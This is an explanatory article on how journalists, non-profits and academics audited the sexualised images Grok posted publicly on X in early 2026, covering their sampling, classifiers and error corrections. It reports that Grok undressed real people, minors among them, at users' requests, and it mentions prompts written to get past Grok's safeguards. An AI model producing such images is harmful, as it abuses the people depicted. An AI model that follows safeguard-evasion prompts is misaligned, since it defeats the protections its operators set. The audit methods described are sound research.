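# Outside audits of deployed image and video models using publicly visible outputs

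## What is an outside audit of an image or video model, and who carries it out?

In an outside audit of an image or video model, people examine the released system without access to its code, weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), logs or staff. Journalists, academics and non-profit groups carry out most of these audits. In a public-output audit, they collect and classify pictures or clips that anyone can already see. In a prompt test, they give the system their own requests and record what it returns.

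The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In the last weeks of 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. By 5 January 2026, outside groups had started publishing measurements.

### The model, the app and the platform

An image model is a program that turns a written request, or a request plus a photograph, into a new picture. A video model does the same for clips. A model is deployed once the public can use it. Almost everyone uses it through an app, which may be a website, a phone app or an account on a social network. The app adds its own filters, prices and usage limits. The result may then appear on a platform, a service where other people see it.

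X users could tag the @Grok account in a post or press an "Edit image" button, and Grok was also available separately from X on Grok.com and in phone apps. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counted three variants and argued that Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. In its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics treats X and Grok as different products of the same entity.

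Auditors have to state which service they examined, because filters differ between services that use the same model. After X put limits on the @Grok account in January 2026, AI Forensics reported that harmful capabilities remained accessible on Grok.com. Measurements of the account are therefore good evidence of how the account behaves, but only weak evidence about the model behind it.

The law follows the same divisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, and to give researchers access to public data. It covers X, but according to AI Forensics it did not cover Grok's website and phone apps in January 2026. In Britain, the Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that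 publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites, and it cannot generate pornography. So a picture that Grok posts on X can count as content shared among users, while the same picture in a private chat on Grok.com generally does not. If the picture in the private chat is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages.

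### What an outsider can reach

A public feed is the most direct source of outputs. For its first study of Grok, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for a picture and 20,000 pictures from the @Grok account, all from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without filtering for particular content. A collection like this shows what real users asked for and received, but it misses anything that users or the platform deleted before the auditors collected it.

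Some private conversations also become visible. Many chatbots have a "share" button that gives a conversation its own web address, and search engines may index that page even if the user never posted the link on a social network. AI Forensics pointed to this feature in a brief that also reported an analysis of two thousand user conversations with Grok. Shared links let outsiders see outputs from an otherwise closed app, but the sample is skewed because people share the results they think are worth passing on.

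With a prompt test, auditors don't depend on what others have chosen to publish. They can send the same request to several systems, or to one system before and after a promised fix. Regulators have also adopted the method. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, recorded that in February 2026 Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom. A prompt test cannot show how often ordinary users make such requests.

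Researchers can also request data from platforms under Article 40(12) of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to give public data to researchers who meet certain conditions. AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group for automated systems, used this rule while building a tool to detect "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that Apple's and Google's app stores made access fairly straightforward but that X refused access. A successful request yields posts, accounts and advertisements, but no data from inside the image generator.

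Only the company has the rest of the data, in logs that record requests across all its apps, including the private ones. The logs can also show when the system refused to make a picture. Without that information, an auditor who finds 500 abusive images cannot tell whether users made 600 attempts or 60,000. On X, the request is a public post, so a failed attempt may remain visible, but a missing picture could also mean a technical fault or a later deletion.

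The company may also have the original photographs that users uploaded, which matter because an altered picture alone does not show whether the person in it exists, what they were wearing before, or whether they agreed. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reported in January 2026 that a sizable part of the visible feed appeared to come from adult performers, some of them AI-generated, who sought attention by asking Grok to undress their own pictures. Regulators can order a company to hand over internal records, but outside auditors have to infer what they can from what is publicly visible.

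### Why Grok was unusually easy to observe

Most image generators deliver a picture only to the person who asked for it. Outsiders don't learn that it exists unless that person posts it, and even then it may carry no sign of which system made it.

On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag the @Grok account and write a few words such as "put her in a bikini", and the account would post the altered picture in the same thread. The request, the requester's account name, the time and the result were all public, often next to the original photograph. AI Forensics identified this public visibility as the difference from standalone chatbots, where users choose afterwards whether to share the result. Auditors could therefore study abusive images without generating new ones.

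Grok's use was only partly public. Indicator cited a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users were trading tips for making more convincing sexual deepfakes with Grok. One user reportedly complained that the public requests would ruin things for everyone else and belonged in private groups. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, so collections of its public images from before and after that date draw on different sets of users.

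### Terms that auditors use

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that fall in a given category. The sampling frame is the set of items the auditor could have sampled, which may be much smaller than the set the auditor wants to describe. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 pictures at random from a frame of 100,000 public ones and finds that 50 are sexualised. The estimated prevalence in the frame is 5%, or about 5,000 pictures. This estimate gives no information about pictures in private chats, because none of them could have been picked.

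Most groups can't sort tens of thousands of images by hand, so they use a classifier, a model that assigns each image to a category. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used Google's Gemini vision model to estimate which people looked young. Wording the categories needs as much care as choosing the classifier. That page defines the age category as 18 or younger, while the group's later policy brief defines it as under 18. Only the first definition includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults in most countries.

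Two categories are particularly important legally. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries, often with no exception for AI-generated images. According to Ofcom's summary, British law bans possession of intimate or sexual images of under-18s, including artificial ones. A non-consensual intimate image is a real, edited or generated sexual or intimate picture of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's agreement. Sharing one was already a crime in Britain, and creating one or requesting its creation has also been a crime since 6 February 2026.

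Auditors of Grok often counted "sexualised" images or people in "minimal attire", and the easiest mistake in reading their figures is to treat them as counts of illegal images. A picture of an adult in a bikini may be degrading and non-consensual and still fall outside a criminal statute. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal under the Take It Down Act, the 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent. AI Forensics thinks the legal definitions are too narrow, and gives the example of an AI-generated image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should cover.

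### Who carries out the audits

Non-profit groups have done much of the large-scale collection. AI Forensics specialises in technical investigations of platforms and AI systems, and followed its Grok data with policy recommendations to the EU. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also works on antisemitism, child safety and climate misinformation, published its own estimate of Grok's output. It also follows regulation closely, as in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), published on its website. AlgorithmWatch has concentrated on how nudify tools spread across large platforms, a problem that Marsh considers much wider than Grok. Offlimits, in the Netherlands, works against online sexual abuse and runs a reporting hotline.

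Newsrooms tend to be faster. Reuters published an early report on the Grok images on 3 January 2026, after its reporters watched the requests come in for a few minutes. The New York Times later estimated the scale of the output, and Wired looked at the more explicit material on Grok's own website. Small specialist outlets also take part. On the day an EU ban on nudify tools took effect, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* on whether the biggest such sites were still reachable from EU countries.

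Independent analysts and academics are a more mixed group. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, produced one of the most widely quoted counts of Grok's images, and Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-detection software, published another. Some academic work examines documents instead of images. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read X's three annual risk reports under the DSA and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

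Hotlines take reports of suspected CSAM from the public and assess them. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation does this, and Ofcom directs anyone who finds such material to it. Indicator noted that the foundation said in January 2026 that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Other auditors rely on hotlines when they come across suspected CSAM. AI Forensics passed suspected images of minors to Point de Contact, a French organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise because it is a "trusted flagger" under the DSA.

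### The Grok episode, December 2025 to December 2026

xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity, to Grok.com in August 2025. For the events of January 2026, AI Forensics and Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, both kept dated records, which differ by a day or two in places.

- Late December 2025: X launched a feature for altering images and videos. Users soon realised that they could have Grok undress people, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, recounts.
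- 2 January 2026: Paris prosecutors confirmed an investigation.
- 5 January: AI Forensics published its first analysis, and Ofcom contacted X.
- 7 January: Wired and AI Forensics reported on explicit material from Grok.com.
- 8 January: The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026.
- 9 January: X limited image generation by the @Grok account to paying subscribers.
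- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok. Both restored access within about three weeks.
- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X.
- 14 January: California's attorney general announced an investigation. X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a step that Ofcom (2026) welcomed while keeping its case open.
- 26 January: The European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA.
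- 17 February: Ireland's data protection authority began its own inquiry, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).
- March: Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI.
- June: Wired returned to the sexual deepfakes on Grok.com, in a report summarised by Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).
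- July: Mike Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, covered a lawsuit by xAI against one of its own users over CSAM made with Grok.
- 14 October: Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, as set out in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).
- 23 November: Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX. By then SpaceX owned both X and xAI, and xAI had apparently taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.
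- 2 December: The EU's ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate content took effect under its AI Act, as announced in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's decision on X as forthcoming. Ofcom had promised a further update on its own case before the end of the year.

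## How do auditors count what a model has already posted in public?

The @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December 2025. Outside auditors could not look at them all, so they examined samples and used those to estimate the totals. Several outside estimates of the sexualised share appeared in January 2026, ranging from 41% to 85%. Much of that spread is probably because auditors covered different days and defined "sexualised" differently.

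### One count from start to finish

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) is a good worked example because it includes every step of the method.

The group first chose a time window, from the start of 29 December to the end of 8 January. Use of Grok's one-click editing feature surged on 29 December, and X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. The choice of window matters a lot when output changes this fast. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. It posted about fourteen times as many in the next nine days. An hourly rate from the first week of January is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary week.

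The next step is to collect posts without filtering them by content. A search for "bikini" returns mostly bikini images, so it can't show how common they are among all posts. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit research group, has this weakness. Its analysts had to search by keyword because of limits on X's API, the interface through which outside programs request data. They collected a little over 1,600 requests to Grok from one hour on 7 January and classed 98% of those about women as sexualised. That figure applies only to requests that matched the keywords, and CIR warned of selection bias. The collection was better suited to studying how requests were worded. More than half contained the same or similar phrases, which suggests that even a crude filter on wording could have stopped many of them.

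The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew 20,000 images at random from everything Grok had posted during the study period. Random selection is stricter than not filtering, because an unfiltered collection can include every kind of picture and still contain too many popular posts, for example if the search tool returns those first.

A sample gives only a share, so the auditor also needs a total to estimate the number of pictures. Someone can get that total by counting the account's posts without looking at their contents. Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a total of 4.6 million for a window two days longer. The totals fit together well because the extra days came before the steepest part of the surge. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized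 images* repeats a claim that many analytics services for X have reliable data because they use the platform's API. If both totals came through that API, however, they would share any gaps in it, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

Then comes classification. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the group used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each picture was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it looked. The definition of "sexualised" covered realistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as any picture of sexual fluids. (Cartoon-style images of children, mostly in the style of Japanese anime, went into a separate estimate of about 9,900.)

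The group gave the classifier's F1 score as 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really belong in the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the classifier manages to flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score near 100% requires both to be high. A classifier that scores 95% could still count slightly too many images or slightly too few, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

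On other sites, auditors may need to run several classifiers in sequence. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the forum 4chan where users request sexual fakes and others supply them. The researchers first kept only sexually explicit images, then ran a detector for pictures that AI had generated entirely, and finally used a third tool to find photographs in which AI had altered only parts of the body. Auditors of the @Grok account could skip the last two steps because they already knew where the images came from.

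Auditors then have to look at some of the material themselves. In the 4chan study, the researchers inspected 200 randomly chosen videos and confirmed that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reviewed the pictures that its AI-assisted process had identified as showing children, to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. A check like this removes false alarms, but it can't recover children whom the process missed. It also leaves out teenagers who might pass for adults, so the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

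The last step is multiplication. If a random sample of *n* images contains *k* of a given kind, and the total is *N*, the estimated number of such images overall is

*N* × *k* / *n*

The group found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, or 65%. It extrapolated this to 3,002,712 images, which implies that the unrounded total of all images was about 4.62 million. Dividing 3 million by the 15,840 minutes in eleven days gives the widely quoted rate of 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which scales up to 23,338. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so ten wrong judgements about age would change the estimate for children by about 2,300, or a tenth. The same number of errors about sexualisation would barely change the 3 million.

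The group did not capture prompts or original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the 3 million images showed unwilling strangers.

### The other counts

AI Forensics published earlier and did not use a total. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), drew on two separate collections covering 25 December to 1 January. One consisted of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok. Bouchaud used a language model from Mistral to sort these posts into questions, image requests and everything else, and found that "at least a quarter" were image requests. AI Forensics later described all 50,000 as image prompts, which the original analysis does not support.

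The later statement that 83% of requesters appeared male also needs qualifying. Bouchaud ran a face-analysis program on the profile pictures of people who had asked for images, and separately looked for first names in their usernames. Both methods gave about 83% male, but only 30% of the profile pictures contained a face and only 27% of the usernames contained a first name, so at least two in five requesters had neither. Bouchaud acknowledged that faces and first names are imperfect proxies.

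In the 50,000 posts, about 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This fits the pattern of strangers altering other people's photographs, but the figures also include ordinary questions to Grok, so they do not measure how many edits were non-consensual.

The second collection contained 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to classify whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure. A person appeared in 94% of the images, and 55% of those images showed someone in minimal attire. The headline figure was 53% of all images, although 55% of 94% is about 52%. Of the images with minimal attire,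 81% showed women. Bouchaud then checked 100 images by hand and found that the proportions held.

Gemini classified 2% of the images, roughly 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed the roughly 400 images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some very young, in minimal or transparent clothing. The count of 30 is the one comparable to other groups' counts of sexualised children.

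Because the collection had no content filter, it also included material that a search for undressing requests would have missed, such as Nazi symbols and propaganda for the Islamic State group. Bouchaud also found more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians. The report does not extrapolate beyond the data collected, which was sensible because Bouchaud did not describe the collection as random, even though it was unfiltered.

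Copyleaks used a much rougher method for *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025). It browsed the photo tab of Grok's account on 31 December and estimated a rate of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's average for 29 December to 8 January was 190 times higher. Copyleaks used a narrower category, counting only images of women who seemed real and had given no clear sign of consent, and the surge had only just begun. But most of the gap probably arises because a person scrolling through a feed sees only a small part of it.

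Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, followed Grok's X account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that she found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualised.

Oh's count included a comparison with the other top five sites for AI undressing, which averaged 79 new images an hour over the same day. The wording leaves it unclear whether that figure is for each site or for all five together. Even if it is for each site, making the total about 395 an hour, Grok produced about 17 times as many. The comparison is still a little unfair to Grok, because "sexually suggestive" is a wider category than undressing.

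Oh's figures are hard to reconcile with the other counts. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the output, Grok was posting about 7,900 an hour in all. Tweet Binder's total averages more than 20,000 an hour over nine days, including the day Oh studied. That day is unlikely to have been a quiet one, because on 6 January X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Perhaps Oh captured only part of the output, or calculated the 85% from a different set of images. Bloomberg did not describe how Oh collected or classified the images, so the 6,700 is best treated as a rough figure, and quite possibly too low.

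Conger and colleagues had by far the largest sample, 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one model to find images of women and another to detect sexual content. Their article links to Grounding DINO, which locates objects in a picture from a written description, and to OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual and other sensitive content. They then reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million, showed sexualised women.

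Chance error is tiny in a sample this large, but other kinds of error remain. The sample covers seven days and the total covers nine, so the 1.8 million figure depends on 31 December and 8 January having resembled the week between them. Conger and colleagues also did not explain how they selected the 525,000 images from a much larger number. They called their estimate conservative, and its scope is narrow because it leaves out sexualised images of men.

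Nana Nwachukwu, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, worked on a much smaller scale, sorting 565 public posts by who was speaking and the kind of harm involved (*TfGBV-Grok Dataset*, 2026). Of these, 481 were direct requests for Grok to make non-consensual intimate images. Another 48 passed on prompts or methods, 7 came from people reporting that someone had been targeted, and most of the rest were commentary or complaints about the abuse.

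The 481 requests make up 85% of the collection, the same percentage that Oh reported for images, but this is a coincidence. Nwachukwu assembled the posts to document abuse of this kind, so the percentage doesn't show how common such requests were on X. The dataset is valuable because it records how the requests were worded. Eight of the posts contained structured prompts, written in a computer data format, that were meant to get past Grok's safeguards. Classifying finished images could not have revealed these prompts. AI Forensics reported that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualised images out of Grok, so the users sharing these prompts may have wanted something more extreme than images of people in bikinis.

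The dataset is unfinished, and Nwachukwu warns of classification errors. The published categories of harm add up to 515 posts, 50 fewer than the total. But the dataset includes each post's identification number, so other researchers can check the coding against the original post unless someone has deleted it.

### The counts side by side

| Study | Window | Sample | Total | Category | Classifier | Hand check | Result |
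| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images (plus 50,000 mentions) | None | Person in minimal attire | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 images, plus those of people who looked 18 or younger | 53% |
| Oh, as reported in The Star | 24 hours, 5–6 Jan | Size not given | None given | Sexually suggestive or nudifying image | Not described | Not described | About 6,700 an hour; 85% of images |
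| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | 1–7 Jan (sample); 31 Dec–8 Jan (total) | 525,000 images | 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder | Sexualised image of a woman | Two models in combination | A selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 images, random | 4.6 million | Photorealistic sexualised image of anyone | GPT-4.1-mini | Images of likely children | 65%, or 3.0 million; 101 images of children, or about 23,000 |
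| Nwachukwu | Not stated | 565 posts | None | Request for a non-consensual intimate image | Not described | Not described | 481 requests |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the figures count only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 53% of images showed minimal attire and 81% of those showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in about 43% of all images. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found with different software and a mostly different week. If women made up the same proportion of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sexualised images, its 65% would fall to about 53%, still well above the other two figures. The Center's definition includes sexual poses in ordinary clothes, which probably accounts for part of the remaining gap.

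The counts of children differ by more. Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of the sample, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 101 are 0.5%, over three times as high. The Center's category is again wider, and only the last few days of Bouchaud's window overlap with the surge. With numbers this small, a few dozen borderline judgements about age or clothing could also make a large difference.

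For most practical purposes, the choice between 41% and 65% isn't very important, because even the lowest estimate comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

### Measuring again after a fix

A company under pressure usually announces a fix, and an auditor can test the claim by repeating the count with the same category and classifier. AI Forensics did this after around half of the images in its first sample showed people in minimal attire. It found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January.

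The group also looked at who was requesting the images. Before X's restriction to paying subscribers, verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription, requested 22% of the images. Afterwards they requested virtually all of them, which shows that X enforced its payment rule. AI Forensics criticised the company for having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

The drop in minimal attire is harder to explain. AI Forensics took it as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, but X did not announce its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing until 14 January, when the second measurement was already under way or finished. X may have changed the filters before the announcement. The set of users had also changed, and paying subscribers might ask for different things.

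The second explanation looks weak. If X had changed only who could use the feature, minimal attire would have appeared in fewer than 10% of paying users' images in December too. For the overall figure to reach 53%, it would have had to appear in at least 65% of everyone else's. Such a large difference between two groups using the same tool in the same week is possible but hard to believe. AI Forensics could test this directly, since 22% of the first sample, or about 4,400 images, would be from verified users. Its brief does not include that comparison or give the size of the January sample.

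Users may also have stopped asking. By mid-January the practice was notorious, and several governments had opened investigations. Some people may also have moved to Grok's own app and website, where X's new limits did not apply. On X, an auditor could tell a change in demand from a change in the filters by collecting users' requests along with Grok's picture replies. If people kept asking for bikini pictures and Grok stopped posting them, the filters were working.

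A falling share can also understate the improvement. Conger and colleagues reported that the subscriber restriction significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted. If output halves while the sexualised share falls from 50% to 10%, the share falls by 80% but the number of sexualised images falls by 90%. A before-and-after audit should therefore report a total for each period, which AI Forensics did not do.

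The measured share of abusive images can fall more than the abuse itself if a model's outputs shift to just outside the category being counted. Conger and colleagues found that after X's announcement of 14 January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A classifier looking for bikinis and underwear might label some of these pictures harmless. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition is less prone to this error in repeated audits because it covers all swimwear and "similarly revealing clothing".

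Auditors can also recheck the same pictures later to measure how well the platform removes abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this on 15 January with the sexualised images of children from its sample. According to Engadget, 29% were still accessible on X, which would be about 29 of the 101. One was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered, at a user's request, to show her in a bikini. The group also found that after a post had disappeared, the image file still opened at its direct web address, so an auditor who checks only whether the post is gone will overstate how much the platform has taken down.

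## How far can the counts be trusted?

The main finding, that a very large share of Grok's public images in early January 2026 were sexualised, is solid. The estimates of how many showed children are much less certain, and none of the large counts established how many images were non-consensual.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the whole. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is

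1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

An auditor who drew many such samples and calculated this range each time would capture the true share in about 95% of them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, so *p* is about 65% and the margin is about 0.7 percentage points. Scaling up to 4.62 million images gives an estimate of 3.0 million sexualised images, plus or minus about 31,000, an error that is negligible in practice.

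The estimate for children rests on only 101 images. Chance variation in a count like this is roughly its square root, here about 10, and the 95% range extends about twice that far on either side, from 82 to 123 images. Scaling up gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the published total of 23,338. The Center also expressed the total as one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, which has a range of 34 to 50 seconds from chance variation alone.

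Bouchaud checked a collection of the same size by hand for AI Forensics and found 30 such images. If that collection were a random sample, the range would be about 20 to 43 images, which does not overlap with the Center's range, so the difference between the two groups' counts is probably not due to chance.

All these ranges assume a random sample, which is how the Center describes its own. If some images were more likely to be picked than others, the formula won't account for the resulting bias, and collecting more images won't remove it.

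Clustering can also make a sample less informative than it looks. Bouchaud lists five abusive requests to alter pictures of young people, all traced to one original post. If an auditor collects whole threads of five near-identical pictures each, 20,000 images provide about as much information as 4,000 independent ones, and the margin of error more than doubles. Drawing images at random from the full set largely avoids this, because it rarely selects two pictures from the same thread.

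### Classifier error

Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of images in the category that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of images outside the category that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is therefore

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The second half of the sum is the false alarms. Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which takes its name from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

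true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the Center's classifier had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each, the corrected share would be (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or about 67%. The correction is small because the missed images and the false alarms nearly cancel out.

A classifier's errors cancel out much less well when a category is rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect AI judge overstates low shares and understates high ones. Rare categories are overcounted because the classifier can raise false alarms on the many images outside the category. The table shows this for a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity on 20,000 images.

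| True share of the category | Images in the category | Correctly flagged | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 13,000 | 12,350 | 35 | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 95 | About 100 | About half |

The same classifier is almost perfect for the common category, but only about half the images it flags for the rare one belong there. Epidemiologists face the same problem when screening for rare diseases, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of positive results that are correct. A count of sexualised images of children taken straight from a classifier would be close to worthless, so both AI Forensics and the Center looked at the flagged images themselves.

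The Rogan–Gladen correction requires both sensitivity and specificity, and the Center's F1 score of 95% gives neither on its own. If the classifier caught every sexualised image but slightly under one in ten of its flags was a false alarm, F1 would be 95% and the true share would be about 59%, or 2.7 million images. If it raised no false alarms but missed slightly under one in ten sexualised images, F1 would also be 95%, but the true share would be about 72%, or 3.3 million images. This range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling error, and it assumes that the Center tested the classifier on a similar mix of images.

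Nothing suggests that the true number lies at either extreme. But the main uncertainty in the 3 million figure comes from the classifier, and the Center could have removed much of it by publishing a table showing how often the classifier was right and wrong.

The correction can be imprecise when the error rates it uses are estimated from a small sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

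With still fewer checked cases, the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests AI systems that recommend products and films, one specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. This happens when the measured share is smaller than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), with a specificity of 96.8%, set the estimate to zero whenever the measured share was below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Under the same rule, an image auditor would report that no images showed sexualised children.

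Common categories need a manageable amount of hand-labelling. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge is fairly poor and the measured share is 30%, about 200 labelled items are enough to narrow the 95% range to less than 10 percentage points. Rare categories need far more. If an auditor trying to measure a category with a 0.5% share checks 300 images outside it and finds no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, twice that share.

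### What checking by hand repairs

Looking at every flagged image removes false alarms but does not count the images that flagging missed. If the Center's process found only 80% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, the sample contained about 126 of them instead of 101, and the estimate for X would rise from about 23,000 to about 29,000.

To measure how many images the classifier missed, an auditor has to search the ones it did not flag, which is tedious when the category is rare. Someone who checked 1,000 of the roughly 19,900 remaining images and found no children could conclude only that the rest probably included fewer than about 60 images of children, which is more than half of the 101 already found. The Center also reports that its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so some of the most serious images may be missing from the 101.

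*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that looks for faults in automated customer conversations and catches only about a fifth of them. If such a judge reports faults in 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and if it reports none, no correction can recover the true share.

Bouchaud's hand check of 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points around a share of 55%. The check would have exposed a classifier that was badly wrong, such as one that labelled every bare arm as minimal attire, but it couldn't distinguish 50% from 60%. The sample was also too small to test the rarest category. If 0.15% of images show sexualised children, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 86% of the time.

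Matching totals don't prove that the individual labels were right. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the AI judge made 8 false alarms and missed 16 cases, but the overall rate shifted by only 4 percentage points. That is acceptable if the auditor only wants a total, but more worrying if the errors fall unevenly, for example if a classifier flags women's swimwear more readily than men's. The paper also acknowledges that the human labellers could see the AI's verdict, which may have biased their judgements towards it. Auditors can avoid this by hiding the AI's label until the reviewer has decided.

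A small hand check works much better when nearly everything belongs in the category. In the 4chan study *From Celebrities to Anyone*, more than 98% of the 200 videos checked passed, and the researchers counted all 8,203 videos as AI-generated sexual content. Allowing for sampling error, probably no more than about 4% of them, or some 350 videos, are something else.

### Missing posts and private pictures

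Bouchaud collected data on 2 January from a period that began on 25 December, so users and X had up to eight days to delete the earliest pictures before they could be collected. Bouchaud found most of the content still online at that point, which suggests that the loss was limited.

Waiting longer would have lowered the estimate much more. Holyrood reported that only 29 of the Center's 101 sexualised images of children were still up on 15 January. A sample drawn that day and scaled by the same total would have given about 6,700 such images instead of 23,338. X presumably removed sexualised images of children faster than pictures of football players, so a late collection understates the share of abusive images as well as their number.

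Age restrictions have a similar effect. On 31 December, an analyst gathered the web addresses of images that Grok had posted. When Wired later checked some of them, some images were no longer available and X had age-restricted other posts. A collection tool that isn't logged in to an adult's account may not receive restricted posts, which are more likely than average to be sexual. Bouchaud's report does not mention restricted posts. An auditor should record how many addresses failed to open and why, because the failures are evidence about the missing images.

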